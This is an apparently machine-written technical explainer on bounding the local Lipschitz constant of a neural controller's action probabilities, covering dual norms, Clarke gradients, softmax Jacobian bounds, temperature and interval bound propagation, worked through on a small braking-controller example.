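# Bounding how fast a neural network's output probability can change over an input interval, and its use in certifying controllers

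## What the Lipschitz constant of a class probability measures

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is L and two inputs lie a distance d apart, the outputs differ by at most L times d. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a mathematician at Bonn. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace this bound to his 1864 study of Fourier series and his later work on when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Machine-learning researchers took it up in the 2010s, after they found that changes too small to see could flip an image classifier's output.

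A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its speed or its distance from an obstacle. The reading is never exact, and the state drifts between decisions. If a neural network outputs a probability for each available action, an engineer would like to know how fast each probability can change while the state stays within given limits. The Lipschitz constant of a probability over the region within those limits is this maximum rate. If the region meets a condition on its shape, the constant equals the largest gradient norm in the region.

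### A classifier used as a controller

Many neural controllers choose from a short list of actions, so they are classifiers whose inputs are states and whose classes are actions. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has five actions, including "clear of conflict", "strong left" and "strong right". *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports checks on a neural version of ACAS Xu that would suit an image classifier equally well. The checks verified 125 input regions in which the network could not switch to any wrong label, and 52 more in which it could not switch to particular wrong labels.

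*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability for every action in a finite set. In its cruise-control problem, the two actions are accelerating and decelerating at one metre per second squared. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per action, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If z is the first action's logit minus the second's, the first action has probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

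A class probability measures how likely the network is to choose a label, not what the machine does in response. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes simulated cars whose "brake" action only lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15, a fault that no bound on p(brake) would have revealed. The researchers had to train a new network whose actions braked, idled or accelerated directly.

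We study the probability of an action rather than the chosen action because only the probability can have a Lipschitz constant. Two states on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close and still produce different actions, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues note that the final label of any classifier is likewise discontinuous, and only the scores behind it can have a Lipschitz constant. For controllers that draw their actions at random, such as Bacci and Parker's, the probability also describes the behaviour directly.

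Consider a controller small enough to check by hand. A vehicle approaches an obstacle and can brake or coast. The input x1 is its closing speed and x2 its proximity to the obstacle, with larger values meaning nearer. Both are in scaled units, with x1 between 0.5 and 1.5 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has two hidden units:

a1 = x1 + x2 + 0.5

a2 = x1 − x2 − 1

z = 2 ReLU(a1) − ReLU(a2)

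p(brake) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here z is the logit of "brake" minus the logit of "coast". ReLU(a) is a when a is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Over the stated ranges, a1 runs from 0.5 to 2.5, so the first unit is always on. a2 runs from −1 to 1, so the second unit is on for some of these inputs and off for others, which makes it an unstable neuron. It switches between on and off along the line x2 = x1 − 1, the diagonal of the input square from (0.5, −0.5) through the centre (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5).

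### Distances between inputs

That square is an input box, the set of all inputs whose coordinates each lie in a given interval. Bacci and Parker's cruise-control problem also starts from a box, with a gap of 3 to 10 metres and a speed of 26 to 32 metres per second. A rate of change over a box depends on how we measure the distance between inputs. The maximum norm takes the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the Euclidean norm takes the straight-line length, and the 1-norm adds up the absolute changes. The maximum norm fits a box well because "within 0.1" then means that every coordinate may move by up to 0.1 at the same time. It also treats one unit of speed and one unit of proximity as equally large, so the scaling of the inputs matters.

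Every norm for input changes comes with a second norm for gradients, its dual. Writing ‖v‖ for the size of an input change v, Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the dual norm of a gradient g as

‖g‖′ = the largest value of g · v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm ‖g‖′ is the most that a linear function with gradient g can increase per unit of input change. Under the maximum norm, the unit change v that achieves this moves every coordinate by one unit in the direction that increases the function. The total increase is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, so the dual of the maximum norm is the 1-norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The definition implies that g · v ≤ ‖g‖′‖v‖, a form of Hölder's inequality on which everything below relies.

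The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in the input. A function with gradient (2, 2) can rise at a rate of 4 per unit of change in the maximum norm, but only about 2.83 per unit in the Euclidean norm. A function with gradient (1, 3) has the same maximum-norm rate of 4, but its Euclidean rate is about 3.16. A Lipschitz constant is therefore of little use unless its norm is stated. From here on, we use the maximum norm to measure changes in the braking controller's input.

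### The constant over a region and the slope at a point

For a function f with a single number as output, such as p(brake), Jordan and Dimakis define the local Lipschitz constant over a region X as

L(f, X) = sup |f(y) − f(x)| / ‖y − x‖, over all pairs x ≠ y in X.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds, though there may be no pair whose ratio equals it. When X is the whole input space, L is the global Lipschitz constant. Enlarging the region only adds pairs, so the global constant is at least as large as any local one and may be much larger. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses local constants because a global constant must cover even distant inputs, so it can be loose and can miss how the network behaves near the inputs of interest.

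Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, warns against confusing the local Lipschitz constant with local Lipschitz continuity. The latter is a yes-or-no property, which a function has if every point has some neighbourhood on which the function's Lipschitz constant is finite. The function x² has this property on the whole real line but has no finite global constant, because it keeps getting steeper. Its local constant over the interval from 0 to 3 is 6. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), for example, use the phrase "local Lipschitz constant at a point" in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to mean the constant over a ball of fixed radius around the point.

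Unlike the local Lipschitz constant, the gradient norm at an input measures the rate of change only for vanishingly small moves from that input, not over a finite distance. The two converge as the region around the input shrinks. In experiments reported in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) found that as they shrank the region, their upper bounds on the local constant approached the norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of all partial derivatives) at the region's centre.

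### Why the constant is the largest gradient norm

For a smooth function f on a convex region, the local Lipschitz constant equals M, the supremum of ‖∇f(x)‖′ over the region. This classical theorem lets us bound the gradient at single points instead of comparing all pairs of points. A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, so every box is convex.

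To see that L is at most M, take any x and y in the region and walk along the segment from one to the other. The total change is the integral of the slope along the way:

f(y) − f(x) = ∫ ∇f(x + t(y − x)) · (y − x) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

By the dual-norm inequality, the integrand is at most M‖y − x‖ in absolute value, so the integral is too. Dividing by ‖y − x‖ gives the bound for this pair and hence for all pairs.

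To see that L is at least M, take a point x inside the region and a direction v with ‖v‖ = 1 along which the slope ∇f(x) · v equals ‖∇f(x)‖′. For small t > 0, x and x + tv both lie in the region, so L is at least the ratio (f(x + tv) − f(x))/t. This ratio approaches the slope as t shrinks to 0, so L is also at least ‖∇f(x)‖′. The same bound holds on the edge of a box by continuity, since the gradient there is the limit of gradients inside. Weng and colleagues state the theorem for any convex, closed and bounded region. They match the gradient norm to the input norm by 1/p + 1/q = 1, which pairs the maximum norm (p infinite) with the 1-norm (q = 1).

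The first half of the proof relies on the region being convex. Suppose the region consists of the intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3), and f is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The gradient is zero everywhere, but the Lipschitz constant is 1, because an x just below 1 and a y just above 2 are barely more than 1 apart and their outputs differ by 1. The proof fails here because the segment from x to y crosses a gap where f is undefined. It can also fail on a region in one piece. On a horseshoe, a function can change gradually from one tip to the other and still take very different values at the two tips, which are close together. The second half of the proof holds on any open region, so without convexity the largest gradient norm can be smaller than the Lipschitz constant but never larger. A guarantee that used the gradient norm in place of the constant could therefore understate how much the output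 can change.

Some published versions of this result omit a necessary condition on the domain. Jordan and Dimakis state their version for any open set, but their proof integrates along the segment between the two points, so it works only if the set contains that segment. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give convexity as the condition for equality. However, they omit this condition from their weaker claim that any K at or above the largest gradient norm is a valid Lipschitz constant, and the two-interval function is a counterexample to that claim for a general domain. If a controller's possible states form two separate boxes, one can avoid the problem by taking the largest gradient norm over a single convex region that contains both, although this gives a larger bound.

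### Gradients at the kinks

The theorem as stated requires a smooth function, and p(brake) is not smooth. Its gradient jumps on the diagonal where a2 = 0, because the second unit switches there. Jordan and Dimakis handle such points with the Clarke gradient, which assigns a set of vectors to each point x. The set contains every limit of the ordinary gradient along sequences of smooth points converging to x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. At a smooth point of a ReLU network, the set contains only the ordinary gradient. ReLU itself has slopes 0 and 1 on either side of zero, so its Clarke gradient at zero is the whole interval [0, 1].

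Their Theorem 1 adds one supremum to the earlier formula. On a convex open region, the Lipschitz constant of a scalar function is the supremum of ‖g‖′ over all points x in the region and all g in the Clarke gradient at x. The proof uses Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function has an ordinary gradient everywhere except on a set of zero volume. The result also covers functions with several outputs, with a matrix norm in place of the dual norm. The function need not be convex, which matters for the braking controller because the minus sign in front of the second ReLU makes z non-convex. Luo and colleagues, for example, state the Clarke definition only for convex functions, which would exclude z.

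In practice, the kinks can be ignored and only the points where the network is differentiable need to be searched. *LipBaB* (2021) explains why: a norm is convex, so its maximum over a convex set of vectors is at an extreme point, and the extreme points of a Clarke gradient are limits of ordinary gradients at nearby points. For a network made only of linear pieces, Splittgerber reduces the supremum to a maximum over finitely many numbers, one per piece. This applies to the logit difference z, but the probability p is curved within each piece, so its slope must be tracked from point to point.

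Software can still compute the wrong slope exactly at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors cannot occur in a network "in general position". For a network with two inputs, this means that the kinks form lines or line segments that meet only at isolated points, with at most two meeting at any point. All but a vanishing fraction of networks are in general position. The braking controller is too, since its two kink lines cross only at (0.25, −0.75), outside the box.

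### The braking controller in numbers

The logit difference is z = 2x1 + 2x2 + 1 where the second unit is off and z = x1 + 3x2 + 2 where it is on. The gradients are (2, 2) and (1, 3), and both have dual norm 4. On the diagonal between the two regions, the Clarke gradient consists of the vectors (2 − t, 2 + t) with t from 0 to 1. The entries of each vector add up to 4, so its dual norm is also 4. The logit difference therefore has a local Lipschitz constant of exactly 4 over the box.

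The gradient of p is the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic curve at that point. At the centre of the box, z is 3 and p is 0.953, so the gradient norm of p is 4 × 0.0452 = 0.181. Both partial derivatives of z are positive throughout the box, so z is smallest at the corner (0.5, −0.5), where the vehicle closes slowly on a distant obstacle. There z is 1, p is 0.731 and the gradient norm of p is 0.786. This is the exact local Lipschitz constant of p(brake) over the box, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p moves away from one half, and p is closest to one half at this corner. At the opposite corner, z is 5 and the gradient norm of p is 0.027.

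The definition in terms of pairs of points also gives 0.786. Each pair here consists of the corner (0.5, −0.5) and the point reached by raising both inputs by h. For h = 1, which crosses the whole box, p rises by 0.262, so the ratio is 0.262. The ratio is 0.711 for h = 0.1 and 0.779 for h = 0.01. It approaches 0.786 as the points get closer together, but no pair in the box reaches that value.

Outside the box, p can change even faster. At (1.75, −1.25), both units are on, z is 0 and p is 0.5. The gradient of z has norm 4 there and the logistic slope is 0.25, so the gradient of p has norm 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. This is the global Lipschitz constant, because the logistic slope never exceeds 0.25 and the gradient of z has norm 2 where only the second unit is on and 0 where both are off.

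How much the region matters shows when the box around the centre (1, 0) shrinks or grows. A box of half-width r lets each input move by up to r:

| Half-width r | Smallest z in the box | Local Lipschitz constant of p(brake) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the centre alone, gradient norm) | 3.00 | 0.181 |
| 0.01 | 2.96 | 0.187 |
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 0.257 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.420 |
| 0.5 (the box above) | 1.00 | 0.786 |
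| 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

For tiny boxes, the gradient at the centre is close to the local Lipschitz constant, which is consistent with what Xu and Sivaranjani observed in larger networks. Over the full box, it is too small by a factor of 4.35. Each input differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.5, so a rate of 0.181 would limit the change in p to 0.090. But p falls by 0.222, from 0.953 at the centre to 0.731 at the corner. The local constant gives a valid limit of 0.393, and the global constant gives 0.5.

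## How softmax turns logit sensitivity into probability sensitivity

In the braking controller, the gradient of p(brake) is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference z. With three or more actions, each probability depends on several logit differences, so describing the effect of softmax takes a matrix. This matrix implies that a probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the fastest-changing difference between its own logit and another. Below, z_1, …, z_n are the logits and p_1, …, p_n are the probabilities, while z without a subscript is still the braking controller's logit difference.

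### The derivative of softmax

Softmax sets p_i = exp(z_i)/S, where S is the sum of all the exponentials. It is easiest to differentiate the logarithm, log p_i = z_i − log S. When z_j grows, log S grows at the rate exp(z_j)/S, which is p_j. So log p_i changes at the rate 1 − p_i when its own logit grows, and at the rate −p_j when another logit z_j grows. Multiplying by p_i turns rates for log p_i into rates for p_i:

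∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i)

∂p_i/∂z_j = −p_i p_j, for j ≠ i

These numbers fill an n-by-n matrix, the softmax Jacobian. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) writes it as diag(p) − p pᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and p pᵀ has p_i p_j in row i and column j. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first row is 0.25, −0.15, −0.10. Every row sums to zero because raising all logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

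Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* that the matrix diag(p) − p pᵀ is also a covariance matrix. It is the covariance matrix of the random vector obtained by drawing an action from p and putting a 1 in that action's position and zeros elsewhere. If one action has nearly all the probability, the draw hardly varies, so the covariances, and therefore the derivatives of softmax, are close to zero.

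### One quarter for a single probability

The chain rule carries these derivatives back to the network's input x:

∇p_i = p_i (∇z_i − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j) = p_i Σ_j p_j ∇(z_i − z_j)

The second step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. The term with j = i is zero, and the remaining weights p_j add up to 1 − p_i. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

‖∇p_i‖′ ≤ p_i(1 − p_i) · M_i, where M_i is the largest ‖∇(z_i − z_j)‖′ over all j ≠ i.

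The factor p_i(1 − p_i) equals 1/4 − (p_i − 1/2)², so it is at most 1/4, with equality only at p_i = 1/2. Over a box, the local Lipschitz constant of p_i is therefore at most a quarter of the largest constant among the differences z_i − z_j. This holds for any norm on the input. Bounding the logit gradients over the whole box is a separate step, and interval arithmetic does it with the least computation.

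With two actions, the inequality with p_i(1 − p_i) is an equality because there is only one logit difference. With more actions, it can be loose. Suppose the probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gradients of z_1 − z_2 and z_1 − z_3 have norms 4 and 1. The formula with M_1 bounds the norm of the gradient of p_1 by 0.25 × 4 = 1. Weighting the two norms by p_2 and p_3 instead gives a bound of 0.5 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.7.

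### One half for the whole vector

Most published constants for softmax instead bound how far the whole probability vector can move when the logit vector moves by one unit. Under the maximum norm, a unit move can shift every logit by one. If z_i goes up by one and every other logit goes down by one, each difference z_i − z_j changes by two. The probability of class i changes at most a quarter as fast as these differences, so its rate of change is at most two times a quarter, or one half.

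Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every ℓp norm, including the 1-norm, the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm. The proof uses the fact that the absolute values in row i of the Jacobian add up to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2. The largest row sum is the Jacobian's norm when the maximum norm measures both logits and probabilities. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its columns have the same sums, and the largest column sum is its norm when the 1-norm measures both. For every other ℓp norm, an interpolation inequality bounds the Jacobian's norm by a weighted geometric mean of these two norms, which is also at most 1/2.

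The constant 1/2 cannot be smaller. If one of n actions has logit ln(n − 1) and the others have logit zero, that action's probability and row sum are both exactly 1/2. For ℓp norms with 1 < p < ∞, including the Euclidean norm, Nair (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) shows that no logit vector with more than two actions reaches 1/2. The norm only approaches 1/2 as two actions come to share all the probability equally.

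Part of this result was already known. *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) quotes Böhning's bound on the same matrix, which arises there as a second derivative in logistic regression. That bound implies a Euclidean constant of at most 1/2. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) also proves the Euclidean case, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives 1/2 for the row and column sums.

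Other papers nevertheless use 1 or 1/4. The value 1 often comes from Gao and Pavel. For a logit change v, they write the relevant quantity as Σ p_i v_i² − (Σ p_i v_i)², then drop the subtracted square. The remaining sum is at most the squared length of v, which gives the constant 1. Nair lists nine papers that assume this constant. Using it does not invalidate their guarantees, but it makes the softmax term twice as large as necessary.

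The value 1/4 is a more serious problem because it is too small for the whole vector. Nair attributes it to *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023), whose abstract describes a bound built from the constants of single softmax outputs. A two-action example shows that 1/4 fails for the vector. Moving the logits from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1) raises the first probability from 0.500 to 0.550 and lowers the second by the same amount. The largest logit change is 0.1 and the largest probability change is 0.0498, a ratio of 0.498.

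So a constant for softmax means little until one knows what it compares:

| Change in the output | Change in the input | Smallest valid constant |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | Largest change in a difference between its logit and another | 1/4 |
| Probability vector, in any ℓp norm | Logit vector, in the same norm | 1/2 |
| Sum of the absolute changes in all probabilities | Largest change in any difference between two logits | 1/2 |
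| Sum of the absolute changes in all probabilities | Largest change in any single logit | 1 |

The last two rows come from a lemma by Akbaş and colleagues and are consistent with the first. Probability changes add up to zero, so the increases and the decreases each make up half of the total absolute change. No single probability can change by more than that half, so a bound of 1/2 on the total gives a bound of 1/4 on each probability.

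### Measurements on reinforcement-learning policies

Nair also measured the ratio of the change in probabilities to the change in logits for softmax policies on two standard control tasks. CartPole has two actions, which push a cart left or right to balance a pole, and LunarLander has four. The agent used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and started from random weights. Nair ran it to collect 25,000 states and added small random changes to the logits in each state. He repeated this for several values of the inverse temperature λ, a positive number that multiplies every logit before softmax. In theory, the ratio for the whole probability vector can then be at most λ/2. The measured ratios grew in proportion to λ and stayed below this limit. The closest was 1.9996 against a limit of 2, on CartPole with λ = 4.

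The experiment confirms the formula for softmax but does not test the policy network, because Nair changed the logits and not the observations. With two actions and λ = 4, a ratio of 1.9996 requires p(1 − p) to be at least 0.24995, so the probability must have come within about 0.007 of one half. An agent with random weights may well produce probabilities that close to one half. A trained agent that gives one action a probability near 1 would produce much smaller ratios.

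### How a range of probabilities sharpens the factor

The factor is 1/4 because p_i may equal 1/2 somewhere in the box. If we know that p_i stays in a range [l, u], the factor is the maximum of p(1 − p) over that range. This maximum is 1/4 if the range contains 1/2, and otherwise it is the value at the endpoint nearer to 1/2.

In the braking controller's box, p(brake) lies in [0.731, 0.993], so the factor is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. Multiplying this factor by the logit difference's constant of 4 gives the exact local constant, 0.786. The factor 1/4 would give only the global constant, 1.0.

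The constant for the whole vector shrinks in a similar way. Yudin and colleagues bound the Jacobian's Euclidean norm by a(1 − a + b), where a and b are the largest and second-largest probabilities. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true norm is 0.388, this bound gives 0.40, and an earlier bound, 2a(1 − a), gives 0.50. On the attention probabilities of a large image-recognition network, the average relative error was 3.5 percent for the new bound and 85 percent for the earlier one. The norm is small when one option has almost all the probability (saturation) and when many options share it evenly, but with only two options the norm is largest at an even split.

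### Obtaining a sound range

A range is useful for a guarantee only if no input in the box can push the probability outside it. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, obtain such a range by dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(z_i):

p_i = 1/(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_i)), with the sum over all j ≠ i.

Every term in the sum grows with its logit difference, so p_i falls when any z_j − z_i rises. Substituting upper bounds on all the differences into the formula therefore gives a sound lower bound on p_i, and substituting lower bounds gives a sound upper bound. With two actions and exact bounds on the difference, the resulting range for p_i is exact. With more actions, the range can be wider than necessary because the differences may not all reach their extremes at the same input.

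If only a range for each logit is available, one can bound z_j − z_i from above by subtracting the lowest z_i from the highest z_j, and from below by subtracting the highest z_i from the lowest z_j. These bounds are sound, but they ignore how the logits vary together. Suppose the braking controller's "brake" logit is 2 ReLU(a1) and its "coast" logit is ReLU(a2), so that their difference is z. Over the box, the "brake" logit ranges from 1 to 5 and the "coast" logit from 0 to 1. Subtracting these ranges gives z between 0 and 5 and p(brake) between 0.5 and 0.993, so the factor's upper bound returns to 1/4. But z = 0 would require both logits to equal 1 at the same input, and the "coast" logit reaches 1 only at the corner (1.5, −0.5), where the "brake" logit is 3. Bounding the difference directly recovers the range [0.731, 0.993] for p(brake).

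The same loss of precision occurs in larger networks. Zhang, Shen and colleagues say earlier methods gave imprecise certificates for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because those methods ignored dependencies among the inputs of softmax.

Wei and colleagues then replace the constant limits with functions of the logits. Their lower bounds are convex and their upper bounds concave, so an optimisation program can use them as constraints. These bounds matter most when softmax is inside a network, because later layers depend on how the probabilities vary with the logits, not just on their extremes. In one test, they allowed every pixel in the input to a handwritten-digit classifier with an attention layer to change by up to 6/256 of its full range. They certified 11.0 percent of 500 images with earlier linear bounds and 46.0 percent with a linear version of one of the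 new bounds.

More elaborate bounds can be looser than simple ones. When Wei and colleagues tested bounds on artificial logits, the earlier linear upper bound for low-probability outputs was on average at least ten times as far from the true value as the constant bound. Bounding p(1 − p) requires only the endpoints of the range of p, so the constant bounds are a sensible place to start.

### Multiplying separate maxima

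If the largest softmax factor and the largest logit gradient occur at different inputs, their product is a sound bound that no point in the box attains. The product is exact for the braking controller's full box only because the logit gradient has the same norm throughout.

As an example of the loss, consider how fast p(brake) can change with proximity x2 alone in a smaller box, with x1 from 0.75 to 1.25 and x2 from 0 to 0.5. The slope of z in that direction is 2 where the second hidden unit is off and 3 where it is on. Over the whole box, p(1 − p) is largest at the corner (0.75, 0), where the unit is off, z = 2.5 and p(1 − p) = 0.0701. The unit is on only where z is at least 3, and there p(1 − p) is at most 0.0452. The maximum rate is therefore the larger of 2 × 0.0701 = 0.140 and 3 × 0.0452 = 0.136. Multiplying the largest slope by the largest p(1 − p) gives 3 × 0.0701 = 0.210, which is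 50 percent too high. Bounding the rate separately where the unit is off and where it is on removes the error in this case.

The error can be far worse. Suppose z rises with slope 1 from 0 to 10 and then with slope 100 from 10 to 20. On the steep stretch, the probability is so close to 1 that its slope is at most about 0.0045. The true constant is 0.25, reached at z = 0, but the product of the maxima is 100 × 0.25 = 25. So a very large product may come from logits that change quickly only where softmax has saturated.

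### Temperature and the ranking of actions

Multiplying all logits by a positive λ preserves their order, so a controller that always takes the most probable action makes the same decisions. The probabilities do change, and Gao and Pavel note that they approach an even split as λ goes to 0. As λ grows without limit, the top action's probability approaches 1, unless another action ties with it.

The Lipschitz constant changes as well, and over a box it need not change in the same direction as λ. In the braking controller's box, z is never below 1, so "brake" ranks first everywhere for every λ:

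| λ | Lowest p(brake) in the box | Local Lipschitz constant | Global Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.470 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.786 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.840 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.133 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.002 | 10 |

The local constant peaks at 0.895 near λ = 1.54. It is small at λ = 0.1 because all the probabilities are close to one half, and small at λ = 10 because softmax has saturated. The controller switches from "brake" to "coast" at the same inputs in every row, so the distance from any state to a switch is also the same. The constant alone therefore cannot measure how robust a decision is. Robustness also depends on how far the probabilities or logits are from a tie, which is why certificates for decisions use the logit margin.

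λ matters more directly for a controller that draws its action at random. At the corner (0.5, −0.5), it would brake 52.5 percent of the time with λ = 0.1 and almost always with λ = 10. Akbaş and colleagues model a large population whose members draw their actions from softmax and respond to one another. They show that a high enough temperature 1/λ, together with a condition on the transition probabilities, limits these responses enough for repeated adjustment to converge to a single population distribution.

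## Bounding the gradient over a whole box with interval arithmetic

The softmax factor turns a bound on the gradient of a logit difference into a bound on the gradient of a probability. We still need a bound on the logit difference's gradient that holds at every point of the input box, but a computer can evaluate the gradient at only finitely many points. Interval arithmetic bounds the gradient over the whole box by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. This takes only a few times as much computation as evaluating one gradient. In exact arithmetic, the resulting bound is always valid, but it can be much larger than necessary.

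### The product of layer norms

A simpler bound, which ignores the box, is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. A linear layer magnifies a change by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU doesn't magnify it because its slope is at most 1, so the product is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used this product to compute a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that changes an image's label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, found that this lower bound was often close to zero for deep networks.

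Under the maximum norm, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. In the braking controller, the absolute values sum to 2 in both rows of the first layer, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and to 3 in the output row, (2, −1). Multiplying the two norms gives a bound of 6 for the logit difference, and the softmax factor of 1/4 reduces this to 1.5 for p(brake). This is larger than even the global constant of p(brake), which is 1.0. The bound is loose because reaching 6 would require a unit change in the inputs to raise a1 by 2 and lower a2 by 2 at the same time, but a1 rises by 2 only if both inputs rise by 1, which leaves a2 unchanged.

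The product is easy to compute and differentiate. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) lists several training methods that penalise it for this reason. It is of little use for measuring a finished controller, because it is the same for every box.

### Ranges forward, slopes backward

The gradient of a logit difference z is a product of matrices:

∇z = w D_{H−1} W_{H−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1

Here H is the number of layers, W_k contains the weights of layer k, and w is the last layer's row of weights for z. Each D_k is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of layer k's activation functions. Only the slopes depend on the input, so a range for every slope gives a range for every entry of the gradient.

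The first step is to compute a range for each neuron over the input box, layer by layer. A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum that enters its activation function. This sum is smallest when every incoming value with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and every one with a negative weight is at the top, and largest in the opposite case. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so applying them to both ends of the pre-activation range gives the range of the neuron's output. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes this procedure, usually called interval bound propagation. Any other sound range also works. For example, Xu and Sivaranjani take a neuron's value at the centre of the region and widen it by the region's radius times a Lipschitz bound for that neuron.

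The second step turns each pre-activation range [l, u] into a range of slopes. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 if l is at least 0 and slope 0 if u is at most 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable and its slope can be anywhere in [0, 1]. The sigmoid is the logistic curve that turns z into p(brake), so its largest slope over a range follows the same rule as the softmax factor. Zhang and colleagues take its smallest slope at the end of the range farther from zero. The same rules apply to tanh, except that its slope peaks at 1. For pre-activations between −1 and 2, the sigmoid's slope is between 0.105 and 0.25, and tanh's is between 0.071 and 1.

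The third step multiplies the weights and slope ranges backwards, starting from w. A positive weight scales both ends of an interval, a negative weight also swaps them, and intervals are summed by adding their lower ends and upper ends separately. The fourth step takes the largest absolute value in each entry's range and computes the dual norm of the resulting vector. This gives a valid bound for every ℓp norm, because an ℓp norm never decreases when an entry grows in absolute value. The last step multiplies the result by the softmax factor.

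```
Input: weights W[1..H-1], row w, biases b[1..H], box [lo, hi]

# forward: pre-activation ranges and slope ranges
for k = 1 to H-1:
    c = (lo + hi)/2;    r = (hi - lo)/2
    m = W[k] c + b[k];  s = |W[k]| r
    D[k] = range of the activation's slope on [m - s, m + s]
    lo = act(m - s);    hi = act(m + s)
c = (lo + hi)/2;    r = (hi - lo)/2
Z = [w c + b[H] - |w| r,  w c + b[H] + |w| r]

# backward: a range for every gradient entry
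G = w
for k = H-1 down to 1:
    G = G * D[k]        # interval product, entry by entry
    G = G W[k]          # interval row times fixed matrix

M[j] = largest absolute value in G[j], for every input j
factor = largest p(1 - p) for p = 1/(1 + exp(-z)), z in Z
return factor * dual_norm(M)
```

Vertical bars around a matrix mean the absolute value of each entry. With three or more actions, the row w for z_i − z_j is row i of the last weight matrix minus row j. The method repeats the backward pass for every other action j, keeps the largest norm, and computes the softmax factor from the range of p_i.

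This version stores each range as a centre and a radius, so each layer needs two matrix products in each direction instead of the usual one, and the whole calculation takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. A version that works with the ends of the ranges can need four products per layer. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) likewise states that interval gradient bounds take at most four times as much computation as a standard forward and backward pass.

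For ReLU networks, the approach goes back to Fast-Lip, one of two algorithms in Weng and colleagues' 2018 paper on fast certification. They sorted the neurons into always on, always off and unstable, and used bounds on the local Lipschitz constant to certify a distance within which an image keeps its label. On one processor core, their algorithms handled networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fast-Lip gives useful robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers.

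### The braking controller step by step

Over the full box, a1 lies in [0.5, 2.5] and a2 in [−1, 1]. The first unit therefore has slope 1, and the second has a slope d somewhere in [0, 1]. Going backwards, the output row (2, −1) becomes (2, [−1, 0]) after multiplication by the slopes. The first layer's weights then give the two gradient entries:

∂z/∂x1: 2 · 1 + [−1, 0] · 1 = [1, 2]

∂z/∂x2: 2 · 1 + [−1, 0] · (−1) = [2, 3]

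The largest absolute values are 2 and 3, so the bound on the gradient norm of z is 5. The exact value is 4.

The forward pass gives z the range [0, 5], the same loose range as subtracting separate logit ranges, so the softmax factor is still 1/4. The bound on the local Lipschitz constant of p(brake) is 5/4 = 1.25. This is lower than the 1.5 from the layer norms, but higher than the global constant of 1.0 and 59 percent above the exact constant of 0.786.

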